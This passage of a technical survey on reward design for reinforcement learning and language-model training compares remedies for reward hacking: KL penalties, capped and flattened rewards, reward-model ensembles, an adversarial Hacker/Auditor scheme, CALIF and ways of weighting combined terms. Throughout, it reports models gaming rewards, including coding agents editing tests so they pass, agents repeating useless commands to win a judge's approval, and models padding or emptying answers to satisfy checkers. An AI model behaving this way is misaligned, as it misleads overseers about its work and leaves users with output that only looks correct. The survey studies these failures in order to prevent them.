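| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its base policy. Penalising visits had its largest advantage over the ordinary KL penalty on actions in the glucose task, where the KL penalty brought no improvement. For the chatbot, each response counts as a single action, so penalising visits is the same as penalising actions. The difference between chi-squared and KL there is smaller than the variation between runs.

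In the epidemic experiment, the penalty prevented the collapse by keeping the policy close to a mediocre base policy, but this limited the improvement to about a tenth of what training on the true reward achieved. The comparison also overstates how well every penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's weight using the true reward, which a designer normally can't see.

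### Limiting what a high score can earn

Capping the reward directly removes the incentive for extreme scores. If no response can score more than 1, behaviour that appears in 1% of rollouts can add at most 0.01 to the average reward, however heavy the tail of the uncapped reward was. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case they describe.

In the three-answer example, capping the score at 1 gives the padded answer the same reward as the correct one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy then writes the correct answer 96.8% of the time instead of 0.1%. But with a cap of 1.5, it would still write the padded answer 83% of the time, so the cap has to be close to the score above which higher scores stop meaning better answers.

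Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, set the ceiling by comparison with a reference response. The reward for training is

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $r_{\text{ref}}$ its score for the reference model's answer. A response that matches the reference earns 0.5, one that beats it by 2 points earns 0.88, and one that beats it by 5 earns 0.993. Going from 5 to 10 points adds less than 0.007. The reward therefore rises fastest at the start of training, where the reward model is fairly reliable, and flattens where exploitation is more likely.

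In one experiment, a language model judged answers from a 2-billion-parameter chatbot before and after PPO training. After one pass through the data, and with a correction for length, the judge preferred the trained chatbot 0.1% of the time when it was trained on raw scores and 70.8% of the time when it was trained on the flattening reward. Rescaling scores between their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%. Clipping them to within one standard deviation of the mean gave 0%, so bounding the reward is not enough by itself.

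The best checkpoint of each run was only slightly better with the flattening reward. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the exact time at which the designer stops training matters less. One base model, Qwen3-4B, didn't collapse even when trained on raw scores.

The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO not having the return-predicting network that PPO trains, which large rewards destabilise. Normalisation probably also weakens the ceiling, because it magnifies small differences in reward within a group.

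### Several reward models, or a trained auditor

An exploit that earns a high score from one reward model may not earn one from another, so some designers average the scores of an ensemble of models. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between models. If half of the error variance is shared, using five models reduces the total by 40%, and adding more can't reduce it by more than half. Models trained on the same preference data tend to share its biases. If the people who labelled the data preferred flattering answers, every model in the ensemble will score those answers too highly.

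A version that needs less compute averages the models' parameters, so that training runs only one reward model. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, averaging five models this way raised the preference rate from 0.1% to 60.7%, a smaller improvement than the flattening reward achieved.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, search for exploits before the real training begins. The method has two stages:

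1. A language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity and learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from responses that people preferred. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so it keeps looking for exploits that the Auditor misses.
2. The Auditor is frozen, and the real policy trains on the gated reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$. Here $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severe the gate is.

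The rewards in the formula must never be negative, because multiplying a penalty by a small $A$ would shrink it, as termination did for the lunar robot.

The experiments covered flattery, length and gaming of coding tests. The table shows results for two of these on Llama-3.1-8B. Helpfulness is a score, and all other figures are percentages.

| Training | Flattery | Helpfulness | Tests gamed | Problems solved |
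|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| PPO with ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| PPO with Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The KL penalty and the ensemble both reduced exploitation but clearly lowered helpfulness. The Auditor reduced exploitation further with almost no loss of helpfulness, because it mostly leaves the rewards of ordinary responses unchanged. Among responses with similarly high scores, exploits kept 5% to 7% of their reward after gating, while genuine responses kept about 80%. However, training the Hacker and Auditor takes extra computation, and the method requires access to the reward model's internals.

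An Auditor works less well against a kind of exploit that the Hacker never tried. One trained only on flattery lowered test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on test gaming lowered it to 19.6%. Flattery and length were more similar, and an Auditor trained on one worked fairly well on the other. The protection therefore depends on the Hacker finding a similar exploit first. Beigi and colleagues argue that a frozen Auditor is safe because it was trained against an opponent trying to evade it. Wong and colleagues' detectors lost accuracy during training, so this claim is worth checking in longer runs.

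### When a checker sees only part of the request

Some rewards leave a whole part of the task unmeasured. If a user asks for an explanation that contains exactly five numbers, a program can count the numbers but can't judge the explanation. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro met one such requirement with little more than the digits 0 to 4. Judge models rated that answer 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for DeepSeek's answer to the same request without the requirement.

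Their correction, CALIF, uses the frozen reference model to judge whether a response still looks like an answer to the request. It removes the formatting requirements from the prompt and computes the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives the response:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the request alone. A bare list of digits is very unlikely as an answer to a request for an explanation, so it gets a low value.

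Rewarding a high value directly created a new exploit. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF therefore rewards a range of values. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt once with the requirements and once without them. The values of these answers, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, set the lower and upper limits of the range. A response whose value falls between them receives the checker's reward plus 0.1, provided it meets at least one requirement. A response below the range receives only the checker's reward, and one above it receives nothing.

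Across five model configurations, training on the checker alone raised the share of prompts with all requirements met from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. With CALIF, the share rose to 34.6% and the quality rating was 4.59. Keeping the answers useful therefore meant losing more than half of the gain in formatting, although some of that gain came from answers nobody would want.

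A stronger KL penalty gave a worse tradeoff between quality and meeting requirements than CALIF did. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a KL weight of 0.05 restored quality to its original 3.98 but left only a 0.8-point improvement in meeting requirements, compared with 6.6 points for CALIF. One likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the policy with what the reference model writes when it also sees the requirements. If the reference model already gives some empty answers then, the policy incurs little penalty for giving them too.

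Yoon and colleagues found that using a stronger language model as a judge led to higher quality ratings than using CALIF, but required running a 30-billion-parameter model during training. CALIF needs at most one extra pass through a model already in memory during training. CALIF relies on the reference model answering plain requests well, so it can preserve that quality but gives little incentive to exceed it.

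### Why some reasoning models train without a KL penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a training method for long mathematical reasoning, drops the KL penalty, which limits how far a model moves from its starting point. Its reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and −1 otherwise, so there is no reward model to exploit. The paper also argues that the limit is unnecessary because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning.

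The closed-form solution shows that a penalty strong enough to keep a model from learning an exploit can also keep it from learning something useful. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 more than a wrong one, and the reference model finds it once in a million attempts. The trained policy would find it at least half the time only if $\beta$ were about 0.07 or lower.

The argument for dropping the penalty depends on the checker's accuracy. Matching a number against a known answer leaves little to exploit in the answer, though it doesn't check the reasoning. Software-repair tests are much easier to exploit, so a verifiable reward alone doesn't justify dropping the penalty.

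The KL penalty can also matter when the checker is exact. Many policies earn a perfect score on right-or-wrong rewards, including one that always writes the same correct answer. Without the penalty, the reward doesn't favour any of them over the others, and the details of training determine which one emerges. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a KL penalty selects one. As the penalty's weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which preserves their variety.

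Removing the penalty can also make training unstable. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), models trained to answer spatial questions about videos easily collapsed without it, and a weight of only 0.0001 prevented the collapse. That weight was too small to stop exploitation. The models learned to leave their reasoning section empty, and when the researchers added a reward for length, the models sometimes earned it by repeating empty tags.

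## How are the terms combined and weighted?

Training needs a single number for each rollout, so a designer has to combine the terms. Designers can use weighted sums, gates, vetoes, a product or a strict order of priority. The choice can change which rollouts training reinforces, even when every measurement stays the same.

### Scoring the same four rollouts

Suppose that the coding agent makes four attempts at one repair. $T$ is the share of tests that pass, $C$ is 1 if the agent deleted the large files, and $E$ is 1 if it edited the tests. We assume that the detectors make no mistakes, and compare five rules for joining these numbers:

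- Weighted sum: $T - 0.3C - 0.5E$.
- Product: $T(1-C)(1-E)$.
- Gate: the weighted sum, except that deletion costs nothing unless the user asked to keep the files. The table shows this rule for a user who did not ask.
- Veto: editing the tests cancels $T$, while deletion still costs 0.3.
- Strict priority: the rollout that left the tests alone wins. If two rollouts tie on that, the one that kept the files wins, and test results matter only if they tie on both.

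| Rollout | Weighted sum | Product | Gate | Veto | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes all tests, keeps files | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1st |
| Honest, passes all tests, deletes files | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3rd |
| Edits tests so that all pass, keeps files | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4th |
| Honest, passes 40% of tests, keeps files | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2nd |

No two rules give the same ranking. With the weighted sum, the group-relative advantages are about +1.53, +0.22, −0.65 and −1.09 from top to bottom. Training then reinforces the rollout that deleted the files and discourages the honest partial repair more than the rollout that edited the tests.

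The sum does this because it subtracts a penalty for each violation, and a gain in task reward can outweigh that penalty. Editing the tests loses 0.5 but raises the share of passing tests from 0.4 to 1, for a net gain of 0.1. A larger task reward makes the penalties matter less. If a full pass were worth 10, the two rollouts with violations would score 9.7 and 9.5, compared with 4 for the honest partial repair.

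When the terms are multiplied, a violation makes the reward zero, however well the agent does on the task. But a rollout that meets every requirement except one also gets zero, so the agent can't learn from partial progress. Suppose an untrained agent meets each of three independent requirements 20% of the time. It meets all three in 0.8% of rollouts, and only about 6% of groups of eight rollouts contain one with any reward. In 99.5% of groups, though, some rollouts meet a requirement that others miss, and adding the terms could give those rollouts different rewards.

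Designers can put a product inside a sum, so that one failure reduces the product to zero but the other terms still give partial credit. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding reward with seven terms. One of them, with a weight of 0.60, is a product with a factor for each test, so it falls to zero if the program fails any test. The reward also gives 0.05 each for the right format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without errors, and up to 0.30 for resembling a reference solution. A program that passes every test can earn up to 0.20 more for speed. A correctly formatted program that runs but fails a test therefore earns between 0.40 and 0.70, while one that passes every test earns at least 1.00.

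A sum can also reproduce a strict priority order among individual rollouts if each weight is large enough. In the example, weights of 2 for deletion and 4 for editing tests give scores of 1, −1, −3 and 0.4, which match the last column. But the same weights don't give a strict priority among policies, because a policy that always passes the tests but deletes the files in 10% of rollouts averages 0.8, twice as much as a policy that always produces the partial repair.

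Under a strict priority, the partial repair would rank higher, and doing nothing would also rank above any policy with the slightest risk of deletion. No single reward can express this ranking exactly, because value would have to jump when the probability of a violation reaches zero, and Bowling and colleagues' conditions rule out such jumps.

### Why a stated weight is not the effective weight

When GRPO normalises a weighted sum, rollout $i$ gets the advantage

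$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \mu_k)}{\sigma_R}$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is the value of term $k$ for that rollout, $\mu_k$ its average in the group and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of the total. A term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies within the group. At equal weights, a term with a standard deviation of 3 has 30 times the influence of one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

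A penalty's effect also depends on how often the violation occurs. If it occurs in 1% of rollouts, about 92% of groups of eight contain no violation, and the agent learns nothing about the penalty from those groups, however large its weight.

Normalising the total also erases some differences between groups. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show this in *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia published in January, using groups of two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. Meeting both requirements earns no more credit than meeting one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The version in the earlier examples would give −1 and +1 in both cases.)

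Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group. It then rescales the results over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The table leaves out that last step.

| First rollout's rewards | Second rollout's rewards | Totals | GRPO | Separate normalisation |
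|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first row, only one reward varies, so only that reward contributes. In the second row, both rewards contribute 0.71, so the rollout that meets both requirements gets twice the advantage.

Liu and colleagues also claim that separate normalisation recovers a signal when all the totals are equal, but their example doesn't support this. Its three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, as in the last row of the table. Unequal weights would prevent this, but then the weighted totals would also differ under GRPO.

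Normalising each term separately changes what its weight means. In a plain sum, a weight of 0.5 on deleted files means each deletion cancels half a unit of task reward. After normalisation, the weight sets the term's share of influence on the update, regardless of its original units. This suits terms with no natural conversion between them, but not a penalty the designer can state in units of task reward.

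It also gives rare violations more weight. If only one rollout in a group of eight breaks a rule, it gets −2.65 on that term (using the same standard deviation as before), compared with −1 for each violating rollout when half the group breaks the rule.

### Does separate normalisation work better?

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a language model chooses a function and fills in its arguments. The model received one reward for a correct call and another for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.81% accuracy and 80.66% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.18% and 76.33% with GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but a model trained that way never learned the format.

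On mathematics problems, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. In the last two rows, a gate limits the length reward to correct answers.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
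| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but without the gate, the model it trained was still less accurate than the untrained model. Training curves for a smaller model suggest that this happened because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. The smaller model learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell during that time.

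Without the gate, lowering the weight on length had no clear effect until it reached 0.25. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of long answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. With the gate, lowering the length weight steadily allowed more long answers, because the model could no longer earn the easier length reward without also earning the correctness reward.

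Gating the brevity bonus on correctness comes close to giving correctness strict priority. A correct short answer earns 2, a correct long answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. Brevity can still outweigh correctness on average. A policy that gives correct, short answers 60% of the time and wrong answers otherwise averages 1.2, more than the average of 1 for a policy that always gives correct but long answers.

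Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable to GDPO. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same tool-calling data and tested them on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO scored 33.82% and GRPO 32.55% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but GRPO led with a 3-billion-parameter model, scoring 36.27% to GDPO's 35.58%. In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, the two methods' average scores differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for three of the four model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. The arithmetic showing that distinctions are lost is sound, but how much the loss matters seems to depend on the task.

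### Weights that change during training

A designer can also change the weights as the agent learns. Lagrange multiplier methods adjust them to meet a stated limit, while other methods are meant to direct training towards what the agent has yet to learn.

An early method delayed the constraint terms. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) first trained simulated agents on the task alone, then switched to the full reward. They tested this on 15 standard control tasks with a penalty for large actions, and on a robot that had to reach a goal while driving smoothly and following a planned path. When agents trained on the full reward from the start with a high constraint weight, many learned only to satisfy the constraints, for example by hardly moving. At the highest constraint weight, agents that learned the task first performed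 it at least as well as these agents in nearly every control task.

The benefit came mainly from the skills learned in the first phase. Resetting the network at the switch lowered performance substantially, whereas discarding the stored experience made little difference. Some agents that had learned the task got worse at it after the switch. The experiments used four runs per setting and no real robots. The same order would be risky for anti-exploitation terms, because an agent could learn an exploit in the first phase and then have to unlearn it.

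The 2026 methods adjust the weights continuously. He et al. observe that a reward the model has nearly mastered can still disturb training. Suppose four rollouts score 0.94, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97 on such a reward, where the differences are only noise, and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 on a reward the model is just starting to learn. The totals are 0.98, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97. Under GRPO, the first rollout, the only one with real progress, gets an advantage of zero, while the second gets +1.63 because of noise. Separate normalisation has a similar problem, because it magnifies the noise to the same size as a real difference.

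Stage-aware weighting (SAW) gives each reward a weight proportional to its coefficient of variation, which is the reward's standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean over the batch. If these four rollouts were the whole batch, the new reward would get about 99% of the weight, and the first rollout's advantage would rise to about +1.73.

The gains were mostly small. In tool calling, SAW raised accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.04 percentage points, depending on the model and whether the researchers combined it with GRPO or GDPO. In summarisation, it raised a 20-point quality score from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. SAW added less than 3% to training time, while a method that compares the gradients of the rewards added at least 159%. The experiments used at most two rewards.

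Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure how close each reward is to its maximum. If $s_k$ is the average of reward $k$ over the batch, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the weight becomes

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting that controls the strength of the adjustment, not the discount factor. Suppose the format reward averages 0.95 and the correctness reward 0.40, with equal stated weights and $\gamma = 1$. The new weights are 0.05 and 0.60. A rollout with a normalised score of +1 for format and −0.5 for correctness would have an advantage of +0.5 under equal weights. It now has −0.25, so training discourages it.

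With this adjustment, models scored higher on correctness than with GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematical comparisons, by up to 5% on one AIME set. On coding problems, the pass rate improved by up to 2.3%. The main mathematical comparisons used one training run per configuration, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Both methods suit goals that need little further training once the agent has mastered them, but are less suitable for limits that must keep holding. If 99% of rollouts delete none of the user's files, a reward for avoiding deletions is almost at its maximum, and $(1-s)^{\gamma}$ cuts its weight to 1% when $\gamma = 1$. The remaining deletions then have almost no effect on training, however much damage they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that the model keeps what it has already learned.

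Another problem with the coefficient of variation, which He and colleagues mention as a limitation, is that adding a constant to a reward changes its weight. If 99% of rollouts keep the files, scoring 1 for keeping them gives a coefficient of about 0.1, while scoring 1 for deleting them gives about 10. The designer's choice between two descriptions of the same event therefore changes the weight a hundredfold.

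*CorrGRPO* leaves the weights alone and changes the divisor. Under GRPO, the variance of the total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the rewards, so a reward with a large scale can dominate it. In an example that Hu and colleagues give, one of three rewards accounts for 91.1% of that sum. They replace each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which doesn't depend on scale:

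$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k (r_{k,i} - \mu_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}} + \varepsilon}$$

where each $r_{k,i}$ already includes its weight, $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ within the group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Updates become smaller when the rewards rise and fall together and larger when they conflict.

All rollouts in a group share the divisor, so it changes only how much the group counts compared with other groups. The order of rollouts within the group stays the same, and a reward with a large scale still dominates that order. When two rewards move in exactly opposite directions, their correlations add up to zero, and if their scales differ, only $\varepsilon$ keeps the advantages from becoming infinite.

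In the coding experiments, CorrGRPO raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.80 to 4.21 percentage points over GRPO, for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With CorrGRPO, the largest model solved 24.12% of the test problems from the training dataset, compared with 15.79% with GRPO, but a smaller share of its programs ran without errors.

### Four kinds of reward for an image generator

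*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used gates and a veto to combine four kinds of signal when training FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter text-to-image model.

1. A preference model scores how much people would like the image. It learned from about five million votes on Arena, a website where users compare images from two unnamed models.
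2. A faithfulness score measures whether the image contains what the prompt asked for. A language model turned 10,000 prompts into about 182,000 yes/no questions in advance, and a judge model answers them for each new image.
3. A constraint score measures whether the image leaves out things the user did not want, using another 26,000 questions.
4. Detectors look for exploits that the researchers had already seen.

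Preference and faithfulness together form the task term, and both are needed. A model trained only on preference won 50.7% of comparisons with the untrained model, and it became less faithful to its prompts as training continued. The preference score combines many qualities in one number, so an image's attractiveness could offset missing content. A model trained only on faithfulness won 36.6% of comparisons.

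A language model labelled each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the constraint score applies only to strict prompts because some users welcome additions. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy to see flowers, while someone who asks for a logo with no background wants nothing extra. Two of the researchers checked 400 of these labels. They agreed with the model on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases, but the model missed 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict.

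To find exploits, Ban and colleagues audited 205 failures of the best model trained on preference, faithfulness and constraints. The model repeatedly added unrequested garbled text and made images look like photographs when the prompt asked for a different style. A text detector checks each image on its own. A style detector compares the image with one from the untrained model, because it is hard to judge from a single image whether the style is too photographic. The style detector runs only when the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

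The program normalises the preference, faithfulness and constraint scores separately over the batch. We can write the results as $z_{\text{pref}}$, $z_{\text{faith}}$ and $z_{\text{con}}$. If any relevant detector finds an exploit, the veto indicator $v$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is then

$$R = \big(z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0)\big) + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{con}}$$

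where the gate $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. Suppose an image for a strict prompt has scores of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3. Its reward is 1.4 without an exploit and 0.2 with one. If its preference score is −0.8 instead, the veto changes nothing and the reward is −0.6 either way.

Ban and colleagues set all the weights to 1 and did not tune them. The effective weights differ because the constraint score affected only the strict prompts, which were about 31% of the training prompts.

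The veto also fails to stop some exploits, because it removes a preference score only when that score is above the batch average. On a prompt where every image scores below that average, an exploit scoring −0.2 keeps its full advantage over a non-exploiting image scoring −1.0, and training still reinforces it.

### What the gates and the veto contributed

The table shows how often each trained model beat the untrained one on 1,000 prompts, as judged by another language model. For the last column, PickScore, a public preference model, replaced Arena's.

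| Reward used in training | Arena preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| Constraint added for all prompts | 0.605 | 0.520 |
| Constraint added for strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Gated constraint, detectors as an added term | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Gated constraint, veto on all prompts | 0.559 | 0.570 |
| Gated constraint, veto only where relevant | 0.635 | 0.571 |
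| Average of the models scoring 0.642 and 0.635 (0.581 and 0.571 with PickScore) | 0.660 | 0.626 |

Gating the constraint raised the win rate from 0.605 to 0.642. With PickScore, applying the constraint to all prompts was worse than leaving it out.

Restricting the veto to relevant prompts helped with the Arena preference model but made almost no difference with PickScore. The gain with the Arena model was 0.076, based on the figures in the paper's table. The paper's text gives it as 0.109, but that is the gap between the veto and the added term.

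The largest difference was between using the detectors as a veto, at 0.635, and as an added term, at 0.526. Ban and colleagues' explanation is that an added term gives the model something new to exploit, because the model can earn reward just by satisfying the detectors. The size of the term may matter as much. If the detectors flag 5% of images, normalisation gives a flagged image −4.36 and every other image +0.23, so a single flag outweighs almost any difference in quality. The comparison included the added term only at a weight of 1, so a smaller weight might have worked better.

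The detectors did not raise the overall win rate. The model trained with the veto won 63.5% of comparisons and the model trained without detectors won 64.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. But the two models often failed on different prompts. The model with the veto clearly lost to the untrained model on 234 prompts and the model without detectors on 204, and both lost on only 92 of the same prompts. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins for the model with the veto and 3% for the other, so the veto probably reduced garbled text.

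The researchers then averaged the parameter changes from the two training runs. The combined model reached 0.660, compared with 0.644 from averaging two checkpoints of the veto run. This suggests that most of the improvement came from combining different rewards. The gap was wider with PickScore, at 0.626 against 0.561.

Each result comes from a single random seed, so the paper's error ranges cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. The researchers also picked the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts, which makes every figure slightly too optimistic. On 791 prompts from another source, the model without detectors and the one with the veto both scored 0.563, the averaged model scored 0.601, and the model with an added detector term scored 0.467. The model trained only on preference and faithfulness scored 0.556, so the gated constraint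 added almost nothing on these prompts.

Human votes on Arena's public leaderboard also favoured the trained models. The original model was rated about 1,133 and the averaged model 1,202, which corresponds to the averaged model winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The trained model was rated 1,190 before averaging, so averaging added 12 points, which is within the margin of error of 13. The voters did not know which model had produced which image. But most of the researchers work for Arena Intelligence, which runs the leaderboard, and both the preference data and the training prompts came from its users. This gave the method an advantage, because the models were trained on the preferences of the people who later judged them.

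### A cap on wasted commands

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes another one-sided design, in which coding agents were rewarded for intermediate stages as well as for the final result. A language model judged whether the agent had achieved some of the goals for each stage, and agents learned to get favorable judgments from it. For example, if a stage called for repeated attempts at a fix, an agent could run the same test command several times without changing anything.

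A program checks each command and flags problems such as immediate repetition or having no effect. A flagged command receives a reward of −1, or its ordinary reward if that is already lower, so the check never raises a reward.

| Final result and stage | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved, stage goal met | 1.5 | −1 |
| Task solved, stage goal missed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Task failed, stage goal met | −0.8 | −1 |
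| Task failed, stage goal missed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The cap matters more than the absence of a bonus, since bonuses and penalties are mostly interchangeable in group-relative training. With the cap, solving the task can't make up for a useless command. If the terms were simply added, with a penalty of 1, a flagged step in a solved task would still receive a reward of up to 0.5.

The last row shows that the cap has no effect on steps that already score below −1. The method also switches off the stage rewards and the cap when more than 0% but less than 75% of the rollouts in a group succeed, because the final results alone then provide a good signal. In those groups a useless command isn't penalized, but it can't earn a stage reward either.

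A 9-billion-parameter agent solved 56.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified when trained with the check and 49.4% when trained without it. Compared with the untrained model, the number of repeated commands rose by 66.8% without the check and fell to almost none with it. The same check counted those commands, so the drop alone could mean that the agent had found other ways to waste steps. The higher success rate is better evidence because it depends on the benchmark's tests, though it comes from only 30 training steps.

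## How do designers choose the terms and find the missing ones?

Designers can tell which term is missing from repeated useless commands, but only after training has produced the failure. They have to choose the first terms before training, and often start from a reward that worked on a similar system. For example, *SP-HLM* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that walks and handles objects. Its designers started with an earlier project's reward, then added terms to track the wrists and ankles and to penalize unwanted foot motion.

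### A walking robot's reward, term by term

*Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a complete reward for a small humanoid that a person controls through virtual reality. The published table divides its 16 terms only into rewards and penalties. The last column below adds each term's role, based on whether the designer would still want the term if the program measured the task perfectly.

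| Term | What the program measures | Weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | Match with the commanded walking velocity | 2.0 | Task |
| Angular velocity | Match with the commanded turning rate | 1.0 | Task |
| Gait | Timing of the feet relative to each other | 0.75 | Shaping |
| Foot clearance | Height of the feet | 1.0 | Shaping |
| Action smoothness | Change in the action since the last step | −0.15 | Constraint |
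| Action rate | Size of the action | −0.125 | Constraint |
| Base motion | Rolling and pitching of the body | −2.0 | Constraint |
| Base orientation | Tilt of the body | −5.0 | Constraint |
| Foot orientation | Tilt of the feet | −5.0 | Constraint |
| Foot slippage | Speed of feet that touch the ground | −2.0 | Constraint or anti-exploitation |
| Joint torque | Torque | −0.002 | Constraint |
| Joint velocity | Speed of the joints | −0.002 | Constraint |
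| Joint acceleration | Acceleration of the joints | −0.000025 | Constraint |
| Joint deviation | Distance of the joints from a reference pose | −0.125 | Constraint |
| Joint position limit | Number of joints at or past their limit | −10.0 | Constraint |
| Termination | Contact by an arm, the body or the head | −10.0 | Constraint |

Only two of the 16 terms reward the robot for going where the operator wants, and together they give at most 3 per step. The penalty for one joint past its limit is 10, so the robot can't make up for it by walking well in that step. The weight on joint acceleration is tiny mostly because accelerations are large numbers in the units used. At 1,000 radians per second squared, the penalty is still only 0.025.

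Foot slippage is the hardest term to classify. A robot that skates across the floor at the commanded speed has followed the command, so a penalty that makes it step instead is a constraint. But if skating works only because the simulator models friction incorrectly, the robot is exploiting the simulator, and the penalty is an anti-exploitation term. The weights also determine how heavily skating is penalised relative to velocity error. A foot sliding at 0.4 metres per second reduces the reward by 0.8 under the published formulas, about as much as missing the commanded velocity by 0.5 metres per second.

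A large termination penalty also removes the incentive to fall early, which can arise when a robot loses reward at every step, as the section on shaping explained. *CLOT* (2026), another humanoid controller, uses both a bonus for staying upright and a penalty of 200 for ending early.

### Four versions of one term

Many walking rewards include a term for air time, the time a foot stays off the ground. According to *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), this term is meant to encourage separate steps instead of shuffling. Designers have limited it differently for different robots, and each limit prevents a possible shortcut.

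In *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, the robot earns the reward for a foot only while that foot stays below half a metre, so it gains nothing from kicking higher. In *ULC* (2025), the robot earns the reward only when exactly one foot touches the ground and the commanded speed is above 0.1 metres per second. Without those conditions, a robot could collect it by jumping, or by stepping on the spot when it should stand still.

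*SP-HLM* goes further and never pays for air time at all. When foot $f$ lands, the robot receives

$$4\,\min(T_f - 0.8,\ 0)$$

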